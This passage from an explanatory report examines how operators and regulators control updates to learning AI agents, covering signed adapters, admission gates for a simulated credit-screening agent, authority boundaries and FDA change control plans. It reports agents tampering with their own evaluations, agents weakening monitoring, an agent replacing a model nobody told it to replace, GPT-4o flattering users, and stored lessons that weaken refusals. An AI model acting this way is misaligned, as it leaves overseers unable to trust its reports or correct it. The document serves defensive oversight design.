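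Signing is even rarer for adapters. NVIDIA and IBM do sign weights, so Red Hat (2026) is too sweeping when it writes that nobody signs weights files the way companies sign other software. But it sensibly advises operators to record who trained each adapter, on which base model and data, and to sign the result.

Signatures protect only operators whose software checks them, and the common serving programs generally leave this to the operator. NVIDIA's server, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which catches damaged downloads. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task, in which the operator has to find the right version of the model, download its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification program by hand. The model can still run if the operator skips these steps.

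vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, doesn't appear to check signatures either. By default it does refuse requests to load a new adapter while it is running. An operator can turn this feature on with one setting, and vLLM's own code warns that the setting is only for local development. Once it is on, anyone who can send requests to the relevant part of the server can add an adapter. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running models, recommends leaving it off and naming the approved adapters, identified by digest, when the server starts.

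An operator who uses Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, can stop a program from starting if its model's signature is missing or wrong. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that does this. Sigstore describes the tool as alpha software, and it checks only programs that carry a particular label when they are created. Someone who can create programs on the system could avoid the check by leaving the label off.

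The tool also checks only when the server starts, which is a weakness for an agent that keeps learning. If the shop's server starts with adapter 41 and later loads adapter 42 without restarting, the tool never checks adapter 42. The shop can restart the server for each update or have its deployment script verify each adapter before loading it. In both cases, the shop has to store the expected identity and the list of approved digests where neither the training job nor a coding agent can edit them.

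## A credit-screening agent with frozen weights, and the alternatives to freezing

An operator can avoid signing and tracking new weights by keeping an agent's weights fixed while it is in service. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes this for agents that help lenders screen customers. The agent may rewrite its own harness, but its weights do not change, and the lender identifies them by digest.

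The argument for freezing the weights depends on what a banking supervisor can review. A supervisor expects a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. If the agent edits its instructions, a reviewer can see that the ownership stake it looks for went from 25% to 40%, and the lender can restore the old text. Nobody can break a weight update into changes that a reviewer can read this way.

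Akhtyamov's claim that a weight update supplies none of the four things naturally is slightly too strong, since the furniture shop can supply all four for adapter 42. But the shop can't give a reviewer a list of what the agent now does differently.

### A rule change in a simulated bank

Akhtyamov tested the idea on a simulated queue of 23,000 alerts. Each alert concerns a customer whose name matched something worrying, such as an official listing, bad press or a political office. It also shows the chain of companies through which someone owns the business. The agent either flags or clears the customer. Under the original rule, it flags a customer if the match is of a relevant type and the stake held through the first company in the chain is at least 25%.

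After 70% of the alerts, the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

- the threshold rises to 30, 40 or 50%;
- some types of match, such as minor bad press, no longer count by themselves;
- the agent has to multiply the stakes along the chain, so that someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the business has a stake of 24%.

In all three cases the old agent flags too many people. Analysts review every flag, so they see every false alarm, but they check only 5% of cleared customers and miss most of those the agent should have flagged. A program that learns from the errors analysts find therefore gets plenty of evidence that the agent flags too much and almost none that it flags too little.

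One program proposes small edits, such as raising the threshold by five points. If these fail three times in a row for the same type of error, another program proposes replacing the whole check with one from a fixed library. Changes from either program must pass the admission gate before they take effect.

### The admission rule

The gate runs each candidate on half of the stored past cases and applies two tests. The improvement test covers the type of error that prompted the change, for example false alarms. Let n be the number of past cases in which that error is possible, which for false alarms means customers the agent should clear. Let b be the number of those cases that the current version gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and c the number for which the reverse is true. Then

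improvement = (b − c) ÷ n

variance = (b + c) ÷ n² − (b − c)² ÷ n³

and the gate requires

improvement − 1.96 × √variance > 0

The candidate has to reduce that error by more than chance would plausibly explain. The regression test covers every type of error. The candidate may get wrong at most 0.5% of the past cases that the current version gets right. This tolerance is above zero because the simulated agent makes random mistakes in 2% of cases, so even a good change turns some right answers wrong.

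In one run, a candidate stopped treating official listings as a reason to flag. Among the 4,561 customers the agent should have cleared, it removed 287 false alarms and added four. This improvement of 6.2 percentage points, with a lower bound of 5.5, passed the improvement test. But the gate rejected the candidate because it would also have got 864 of the 6,696 previously right answers wrong (12.9%). The gate later admitted a check that multiplied the stakes along the chain. This check cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and turned 21 right answers wrong (0.31%).

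The gate relies on labels that mark which past answers were right, and a new interpretation changes which answers those are. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because the correct new behaviour counted as a mistake under the old rule. In the proposed design, compliance staff therefore write the new rule as a short program that relabels the stored cases, and the software looks for an edit that makes the agent follow the rule.

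The gate writes a record before any change takes effect, with the cause, the test result, the digests of the harness before and after, and the account that deployed it. It also records rejected changes. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. The chain was intact in all 540 logs from the experiments. The account named in the simulated records is the gate's own. A lender could add a person's approval before deployment, but the simulation didn't include one. Akhtyamov describes digests but no signatures.

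### With the gate and without it

For comparison, the same programs ran with a weaker check, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases. The table covers 90 runs of each version.

| | With the gate | With the weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on held-out history | 0 | 309 |
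| Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The weaker check worked well when only the threshold had changed, because raising the threshold was the right repair. It failed badly in most of the other settings. In one, the agent missed an average of 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged. Its false alarm rate was still as low as a perfectly updated agent's, so a manager who looked only at false alarms would have thought the update a complete success.

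The gate was sometimes too strict. In the hardest setting, the correct replacement affected so many cases that random mistakes alone pushed it past the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected it 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. When the tolerance was doubled to 1%, all ten runs recovered. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the tolerance to the number of random mistakes expected from a change.

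The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate used every second past case, the audit used the rest, and the same rule labeled both halves, so a change that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. Akhtyamov calls this audit "weak by construction". The comparison with the weaker check and the results on later cases, where the gated agent missed only about 2% of flags, are more informative.

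The simulation also contains no language model. A fixed program with random errors stands in for the agent, and the proposals are random picks from a short list that includes the right answer. The simulation shows that the gate can choose well among the proposed changes, but not whether an agent writing its own instructions would propose good ones or find new ways to cause harm.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a similar gate with four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When an agent did badly on a task, it wrote itself a new rule. The gate then replayed up to three past failures and two past successes with the rule applied, and kept the rule only if at least one failure improved and nothing got noticeably worse. Of the 383 rules the gate rejected after replay, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem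 they were written for but damaged something that used to work. The agents performed better with the gated rules than with no rules in all 16 comparisons, though the difference was clearly larger than chance in only two.

Two replayed successes are a small sample of what an agent does. If no suitable past session exists, the gate checks the next three sessions instead and can't detect damage elsewhere. The 55% figure is therefore good evidence that harmful side effects are common, but it doesn't show how many got past the gate.

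The gate does not protect against a vendor changing the model behind a closed service. Akhtyamov leaves this problem unsolved but suggests regularly asking the model a fixed set of questions, though this can miss a change. In a test described in *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so the test would not have shown a swap from one to the other.

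### Fifty small losses

The regression test compares each candidate with the version it would replace, as the furniture shop's nightly test did, so the permitted losses can add up. If 50 changes each passed the test but lost 0.5% of the remaining right answers, the agent would keep 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, of the answers it originally got right. In the example, it would lose about 1,480 of its 6,696 right answers.

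The improvement test doesn't prevent this because it counts only one type of error. Suppose a candidate removes four false alarms and adds none, but misses 33 customers whom the current version correctly flags. The gate would admit this change, which does far more harm than good, because four fixed errors are just enough to pass the improvement test and 33 of 6,696 is just under 0.5%. If all the losses over 50 changes were missed flags, the agent would miss more than 40% of the roughly 3,500 customers it should flag in the stored cases.

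This is a worst case, and real changes would probably lose fewer answers and regain some. But the published experiments could not have revealed the problem, because the gate never admitted more than four changes in a run.

Like the shop, the lender can also compare every candidate with the last version that people reviewed in full, and keep that reference fixed until the next full review. If it allowed a total loss of, say, 2% from that reference, four changes that each lost the full 0.5% would pass, and the gate would refer a fifth to a person. A separate limit on missed flags would stop the agent from accepting more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms.

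The lender also has to relabel the reference cases when the supervisor changes the rule, since some of the reference version's answers will no longer be right. A related safeguard from Tayebati and colleagues reruns all stored cases with all current rules together. The check fails if any case has become noticeably worse, even if others have improved. This can also catch rules that are harmless separately but conflict when combined.

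### What instructions can't teach

Freezing the weights limits what an agent can learn. Instructions can tell an agent to check the effective stake, but they can't reliably give it a skill that the model lacks. In MetaClaw's 30-day test, for example, Kimi K2.5 completed more files only when it had training as well as written rules. Akhtyamov accepts this limit for regulated work and would leave tasks that need missing skills to engineers.

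Freezing is often a reasonable trade for a lender, because many of the changes in its work are to rules that people have already written down. It is harder to accept for an agent that has to learn a customer's programming style or a new kind of document. Even with frozen weights, someone will eventually have to test and approve a replacement, because the lender will want a better model or the old one will become unavailable. These decisions are rare enough for people to make each one carefully.

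### Agents that get less safe with fixed weights

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, as Shao and colleagues found with their coding agent. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and use them later, without changing any weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents collected these lessons, for four of the seven models.

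| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

The three smaller Qwen models also became less safe on every test. The stored lessons describe how to finish a task, which makes an agent more likely to carry out the next request, including one it should refuse. In a follow-up with GPT-4o on BrowserART, 51% of harmful requests succeeded with the lessons and 38% with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts don't explain the result.

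Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Liu and colleagues' attempt to protect refusals during training had a similar drawback.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, studied personal assistants that could edit their instructions, memory procedures or tools. Assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests and unchanged assistants failed none, but these figures are misleading alone because the researchers searched for tests that only the changed assistants would fail. Across all attempts in the search, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the researchers were still looking for cases in which self-modification did harm. The changed assistants were also more useful, completing 47.2% of the 720 test tasks instead of 35.7%.

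These studies show that a lender can't treat fixed weights as proof of safe behaviour. They are weaker evidence against the claim that harness changes are easier for people to review than weight changes. In Das and colleagues' tests, one assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if asked, when the safe default was to always remove them. Someone who read the tool's code could find that setting and change it.

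But someone has to read the code, or the gate has to test for the fault. Akhtyamov's gate would miss any loss of safety that the stored cases don't cover. Each of those cases is a customer to flag or clear, so a lender should add requests that the agent ought to refuse, and count it as a regression if the agent stops refusing any of them.

### Sorting changes by how well people can check and undo them

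Some operators will want the benefits of training. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose a rule for deciding which changes an agent platform may make without a person, based on whether the operator can undo the change and whether anyone has measured how good the checker is. Wang and Qi work for Uniphore, which applies the rule on its own platform.

A change counts as recoverable if the platform kept the old version and can restore it. Otherwise, someone has to build a repair, and the checker that approved the mistake has to approve the repair too.

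To measure a checker's strength, the platform compares its verdicts with those of a trusted reference and calculates a correlation between −1 and 1. Suppose TP is the number of good results it passes, TN the number of bad ones it fails, FP the number of bad ones it passes and FN the number of good ones it fails. Then

strength = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In Wang and Qi's test, a language model judged 80 attempts at airline service tasks. It passed 30 of the 38 good attempts and 4 of the 42 bad ones, which gives a strength of 0.70. Accuracy can be misleading. If nine in ten results were good, a checker that passed everything would be 90% accurate but have a strength of zero.

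| | Old version kept | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| Checker measured and strong enough | No person needed: edits to prompts, tools and skills | A person signs off |
| Checker weak or never measured | A person signs off: weight updates | A person signs off: training that overwrote the only checkpoint |

Weight updates need a person here, even though the platform can easily restore the previous adapter, because a language model judges the updates. Wang and Qi found that such a judge can fail without anyone noticing. One of theirs scored how varied a set of training data was, and its instructions told it to mark down sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. The version the platform was using gave the same score, 0.250, in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four-fifths. It produced no error, so it had seemed to work. Nine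 of the 37 set-ups they tested failed in this way.

They recommend a simple test, which is to remove the information the judge is supposed to use and see whether its scores change. If they don't, the judge wasn't using it. Writing the requirement as a number also helped. When the instructions set a maximum score for sets in which one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge followed the requirement in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 with the original wording.

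The experiments also support keeping old versions. Restoring a saved prompt returned an agent's results to normal, within the usual variation between runs. When the researchers hid the old prompt and had a program write a replacement, the three attempts matched the original agent's results on only 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent. An operator who overwrites its only checkpoint and then tries to remove the fault by training may also fail to recover the original behavior, though the researchers tested only prompt edits.

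Three admitted prompt edits altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, but the average score barely moved because about as many tasks improved as got worse. A gate should therefore check which cases changed, as Akhtyamov's does, and not only the average score.

The experiments didn't test the rule for weights, which is a judgement about Uniphore's platform. They also didn't establish how strong a checker has to be. Weaker checkers tended to choose worse changes, but with 20 test tasks the trend could easily have been chance.

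Under the rule, the furniture shop could still update its weights without asking a person every night. The shop already keeps its old adapters, and the head of support could label a set of past conversations as good or bad and measure how often the automatic test agreed with her. According to Wang and Qi, showing that a checker passes no more than 5% of bad results takes about 59 separate bad examples, all of which it must reject. She would have to repeat the measurement whenever the shop changed the test or the model behind it, because the old result would no longer apply.

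### Letting the weights change inside a signed boundary

An operator can also let the weights change freely and fix what the agent is allowed to do. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this. The operator writes down the agent's purpose, what it must never do and the most authority it may have. The agent's identity is the digest of this document, which anyone can recompute when the agent starts. The agent's weights, memories and skills are not part of the document, so they can change without affecting the digest.

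Another program, the gate, intercepts every action and works out its effect, such as reading a secret or changing a test. It allows the action only if the operator has permitted that effect. The agent can give up authority by itself, but it can gain authority only through a new document signed by the operator, which changes the digest.

The gate checks an action's effects rather than its name, because names are easy to change. An agent that isn't allowed to edit its tests could write a script called "tidy up" that edits them. The gate also has to check the effects of combined actions. An operator might allow an agent to read a password and to send messages, but not to send the password in a message.

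Qin and colleagues prove that, over any number of actions,

chance of exceeding the permitted authority ≤ chance that the gate misjudges an effect + chance of a bypass of the gate + chance of a forged digest

The right-hand side does not depend on how badly the agent has learned. If training gives the agent a completely wrong idea of what is safe, it will propose more actions that the gate refuses, but it won't gain any authority. The operator no longer has to establish that every new set of weights is well behaved in this respect, only that one unchanging program is correct.

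That program is hard to write. The researchers tried 32 disguised forbidden actions on four gates. A gate that checked only names let 75% through, and the most thorough gate, which tracked what each action touched as it ran, let none through. But the researchers built the thorough gate after one type of attack in the test had beaten earlier gates, so new attacks might do better. When an agent can run any command, no program can work out every effect in all cases, so the practical answer is to give the agent a limited set of actions that the gate can follow.

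The other weaknesses come from the people involved. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues warn that the operator may draw the boundary too tightly or too loosely, and that people asked for signatures too often will stop reading what they sign. They suggest a lighter approval for routine requests. They disclose that they built the system they use as an example, and know of no demonstration that follows one agent through its whole working life.

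### What a fixed boundary lets through

A boundary limits what an agent can do, but not how well it uses its permissions. The credit agent must be able to both flag and clear customers. If a bad update caused it to clear nearly everyone, as happened in many of the simulated runs with the weaker check, each decision would still be within its authority, so the gate would not stop any of them.

The furniture shop has the same problem. Suppose its agent may refund up to $100 per order. Adapter 42 could double the number of refunds without exceeding that limit. A daily maximum would help here, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand. No limit on actions would have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users, since the harm was in the text of its answers.

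So the shop would still need to test each adapter's behaviour. The boundary limits the damage a bad adapter can do if the tests miss it. It is particularly useful against an agent like Irregular's, which replaced a shared model that nobody had told it to replace.

A fixed boundary can also be too generous after an update. The shop allowed refunds of up to $100 because it had tested adapter 41, and that test is weak evidence about adapter 42. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should depend on evidence about its current state, so it wouldn't automatically keep its permissions after an update that could matter. The shop might require a person to approve every refund until adapter 42 passes its tests, then restore the $100 limit. The operator would still set a maximum that good test results could not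 raise.

This also covers actions already waiting in a queue. In Shajari's example, an agent gets permission for a trade, but new evidence reduces its trading limit before the trade goes through. Each permission has a version number, so the system can reject the outdated permission and make the agent apply again. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading. The design needs up-to-date tests for every update, which is a burden for a team that trains nightly, though less so if most updates pass within minutes.

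### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

All these designs fail if the agent can change the gate. An agent that learns from its scores has a reason to change it, because editing a test can be easier than passing it. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with software tasks, agents without a gate tried to tamper with their own evaluation, and on the hardest task they tried in every run.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened monitoring. An operator that relies on monitoring to discover bad updates may miss one if the updated agent can also change the monitoring, because the agent's record may look better while its behaviour gets worse.

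The data and settings the gate relies on need protection as well as its code. In the credit example, the gate rejected the candidate that ignored official listings because it would have got 864 past cases wrong. If the agent could relabel those cases as customers to clear, the same candidate would pass even though the gate was working as written. The agent must therefore have no way to change the stored cases, their labels, the rule that produces the labels, the tolerance or the reference version. Tayebati and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases and the record of admitted rules out of reach of the agent's tools, but they assume the agent doesn't try to get around these limits.

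The log also needs protection from the gate. Each record is linked to the one before, but someone who controls the whole log could delete an entry and recompute every later digest, and the log would still pass the check. The lender can detect this by regularly copying the latest digest to a machine that neither the agent nor the gate can write to, because a rebuilt log would no longer match the copy.

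People will sometimes need to change the gate, for instance to adjust the tolerance or relabel the cases after a new ruling. They should do so from an account the agent can't use, and a second person should sign the change. Loosening the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% is a one-line edit, but it applies to every later update.

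## The FDA's predetermined change control plans: approving future updates in advance

The lender in Akhtyamov's simulation sets its own admission rule. A company that sells medical devices in the United States can submit such a rule to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a document called a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the rule, the company can release every update that follows it without asking again, but it generally needs a new application to change the rule itself.

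### Why a learning device needed a new kind of permission

Software can count as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA authorises devices in three main ways. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no such equivalent, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. After authorisation, the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

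That works for a pump whose design changes every few years. But retraining a diagnostic model can change any of its answers, so a manufacturer that retrained every month might have to apply twelve times a year. According to its records, the FDA received a 510(k) submission for one lung-scan program on 30 June 2025 and issued a decision on 7 November, 130 days later. At that pace, a manufacturer that waited for each decision before submitting the next update could release fewer than three a year.

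The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024.

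The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the FDA removed references to Biden-era AI policy from this version. The agency's summary describes the same three parts of a plan as before. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed separate guidance on plans for all types of device among the topics to finalise.

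### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer couldn't use a plan to turn a lung program into a heart program. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether all copies will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt to its own patients, and whether a person or a program will put the changes into effect.

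The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four stages:

- For data, the manufacturer describes how it will collect and label new cases and how it will keep test cases separate from training cases. The test cases should generally come from different sites.
- For retraining, it identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the patients.
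- For performance, it sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and it compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one.
- For release, it explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA expects a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan to commit to recording any test failure it can't resolve and not releasing that change. The manufacturer may repeat a test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, say, a server crashed, but a manufacturer that looks hard enough for unrelated causes could keep retesting until a bad update passes.

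In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why both are necessary, because each training change had looked beneficial alone. The manufacturer writes this assessment before the changes exist, so the tests in the protocol have to show whether its predictions were right.

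### When an update falls outside the plan

The manufacturer can release and document a change under the plan only if the plan describes the change and the manufacturer made it according to the protocol. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the ordinary rules apply, and a minor change may still need no submission. If the plan describes the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, for example by releasing a model that missed its pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission first.

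If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order against the company. OpenAI, by contrast, set the rules for GPT-4o's launch itself and decided for itself what to do when they proved inadequate.

The manufacturer still has to approve each update internally. Under the FDA's quality rules, it must review and approve changes to a device's design, record the changes and approvals, and keep the records for the device's expected life and at least two years after release. The protocol should also require the manufacturer to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. If the manufacturer later applies for a different change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review those updates again, but it needs to know the device's current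 state.

The law also limits how far successive updates can move devices on the market away from what the FDA reviewed. To show that its device is equivalent to one with a change control plan, a competitor must compare it with the version that existed before any planned changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Many devices must also carry a unique identifier, and a new version needs a new one, so a hospital could tell two versions apart. ChatGPT's users couldn't do this with GPT-4o. The identifier doesn't prove which weights are running, though a digest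 could.

### Fibresolve, a program that reads lung scans

Fibresolve, the lung-scan program in the FDA's records, is made by Imvaria, a company in Berkeley, California. It analyses a chest CT scan and reports whether the scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use the result with other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy. The software runs in the cloud, so hospitals don't hold the weights.

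The FDA (2025) published Imvaria's summary of the plan, which permits three kinds of change, with its clearance letter. Imvaria has since described a second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the two documents.

| Permitted change | Imvaria's reason | What version 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| New model architecture | Better accuracy, consistency and speed | Adds a second network of a newer type to the original one |
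| New training data | Works better across different patients, with less bias | Uses the same group of patients as version 1 |
| Inputs other than the scan | Better accuracy, with each input's contribution shown | Adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity |

The scan must remain an input, and the patients and purpose stay the same. Each new version must perform no worse than the previous one, within a set margin, under the statistical standards Imvaria used for the original device. The public summary doesn't give the margin or describe the test data.

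In the paper, Imvaria tested the two versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres, 83 of whom had the disease. A panel of specialists had established each diagnosis, supported by tissue samples in 94.7% of cases. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with the disease (41.0%), and version 2 found 37 (44.6%). Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 188 (86.6%), and version 2 cleared 191 (88.0%).

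These small gains could be due to chance. The published figures imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. But Imvaria only had to show that version 2 was not much worse. It estimated that version 2's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it found, was between 1.2 percentage points lower and 9.1 points higher than the earlier version's. The plan allowed a drop of up to 10 points, so version 2 passed easily.

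A 10-point margin is generous. With an estimate about as precise as this one, a version that found four fewer patients than version 1 could have passed. If each version only had to stay within 10 points of the previous one, performance could fall considerably over a few updates.

Imvaria's other, much stricter requirement is that a new version meet the original device's targets, one of which is to show that sensitivity is above 30%. If the company applies that test to all 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of them. Version 1 found 34, so a version that found four fewer would fail. The fixed target therefore does more than the comparison between versions to prevent gradual decline.

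Imvaria also kept version 1 in service, and the software used it for the 29 of 300 patients whose lung capacity data was missing. This should make a rollback easier, because the old weights are already running.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Imvaria's staff helped write the paper, and the patients' data date from 2005 to 2018, although the FDA expects a manufacturer to explain how newer data will supplement or replace old data. The paper also dates the plan to the device's original authorisation in 2024, but the 510(k) summary shows that Imvaria added it in the 2025 submission. The summary is the better source for the date because it was part of the submission the FDA cleared.

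### How many devices have a plan, and whether any update themselves

In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. 510k Database's *PCCP* gives an unofficial count of 113 submissions with authorised plans through 2025, and microbiology had the most, with 37.

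The second count probably includes devices without AI, since the law allows plans for other devices too. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices by August 2026. Even if all 113 devices in the second count used AI, they would equal only about 8% of that number. The comparison is rough because the two counts end at different dates and may cover different kinds of authorisation.

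When the December 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their models didn't change by themselves in use. Fibresolve still works that way, because Imvaria retrains and tests the model before releasing it. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the updates and discuss the plans with the agency before applying. No authorised device that retrains itself in use is publicly known. The plans are therefore good evidence that a regulator can approve a range of updates in advance, but little evidence about approving updates that no person will check.

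### What a coding or office agent lacks

Fibresolve's plan works because the program has a narrow task, a measurable outcome and a fixed test set. The table shows how far other agents meet these conditions.

| | Narrow task | Measurable outcome | Fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibresolve | Yes, one yes-or-no answer about a scan | Yes, the final diagnosis | Yes, 300 patients |
| Furniture shop's agent | Mostly, deliveries and refunds | Partly, because staff can label past refunds as right or wrong | Possible, but the shop has to revise it when its products or policies change |
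| Coding agent | No, any change to any program | Partly, because automatic tests catch broken code better than insecure or confusing code | Yes, but it covers only a sample of the work |
| Office agent | No, email, documents, calendars and whatever else people ask for | Rarely, because two good managers may answer the same email differently | Possible for routine tasks |

The breadth of an agent's work causes the most trouble. The FDA expects a manufacturer to show that an update preserves the abilities it wasn't meant to change. For Fibresolve, that means checking a few error rates, overall and for different groups of patients. Testing an office agent on 40 kinds of task, with 300 cases for each, would take 12,000 cases per update, each with an agreed right answer. If each of the 40 tests wrongly failed a harmless update 5% of the time, and the tests were independent, about 87% of harmless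 updates would fail at least one. Loosening the tests would reduce these false failures but let more harmful updates pass.

Even 40 tests would cover only the tasks the vendor had thought of. A vendor can add a test of refusals because Shao and colleagues' experiments showed that self-training can weaken them, but it can't add one for a side effect nobody has seen yet.

A fixed test set also becomes less reliable the more often a vendor uses it. If Imvaria tests one new version a year on its 300 patients, a harmful version has few chances to pass by luck. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce about 1,750 versions a year. If 200 of those were harmful and one harmful version in a hundred passed by luck, two would reach users. The vendor may also start choosing training methods because they do well on that set. It could keep a second set and use it only a few times a year, but it would then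 learn of a decline later.

The method suits some parts of an agent's work better than others. The furniture shop could write a plan for refund decisions that allowed nightly retraining on new conversations but no new tools or higher refund limits. It could test each adapter on labelled refund requests that it never used for training, and compare the results with those of the previous adapter and the one it had tested in full. These tests might still miss a fault, as happened when adapter 42 passed a test on old refund cases. The monitoring that the FDA expects after release would help, because if the shop checked refunds every morning, it could notice the doubling before Thursday.

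For a coding agent, a vendor could limit its plan to changes it can measure, such as fewer invalid commands or faster answers, and have people review anything broader. Keeping the weights within that limit is harder, because training aimed at one measure can also change other behaviour, as Composer's clarifying questions showed. Imvaria also can't predict everything that retraining will do to its model, Fibresolve. But Fibresolve gives only a yes or a no, so any harmful change has to show up as a wrong answer about a scan. A coding agent can cause harm in many more ways.

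An agent's operator may also have no regulator to submit a plan to. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider determines in advance, but a company that buys a coding agent outside the EU would have to ask the vendor to include a plan in the contract. The plan could list the changes the vendor may make without notice, the tests each version must pass and the scores below which the vendor will withdraw a version. The customer would have less power than the FDA to enforce the plan, but it could cancel the contract or claim damages if the vendor broke the terms.

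Such a contract should include the training reward in the plan, so that the vendor couldn't change it without notice, as Cursor could. A device manufacturer that changed its retraining method would generally need the FDA's permission before using the new one.

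## The EU AI Act: when an update counts as a new system and who answers for it

The European Union, like the FDA, lets a company plan updates in advance, but the company often assesses the plan itself. This rule is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for systems already in use apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check. Others are used for a purpose on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The furniture shop's agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about sofa deliveries isn't on the list, but a program that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

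Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. The deployer is a company that uses the system in its work. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes, as a MetaClaw owner might, is not a deployer.

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk, no outside body takes part. The provider then attaches the CE marking to declare that the system complies. This marking is the closest the Act comes to a signature on an update, but unlike a signed digest, it doesn't identify the weights.

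### Which changes require a new assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the Act's definitions, a change to a system after its release is a "substantial modification" under these conditions:

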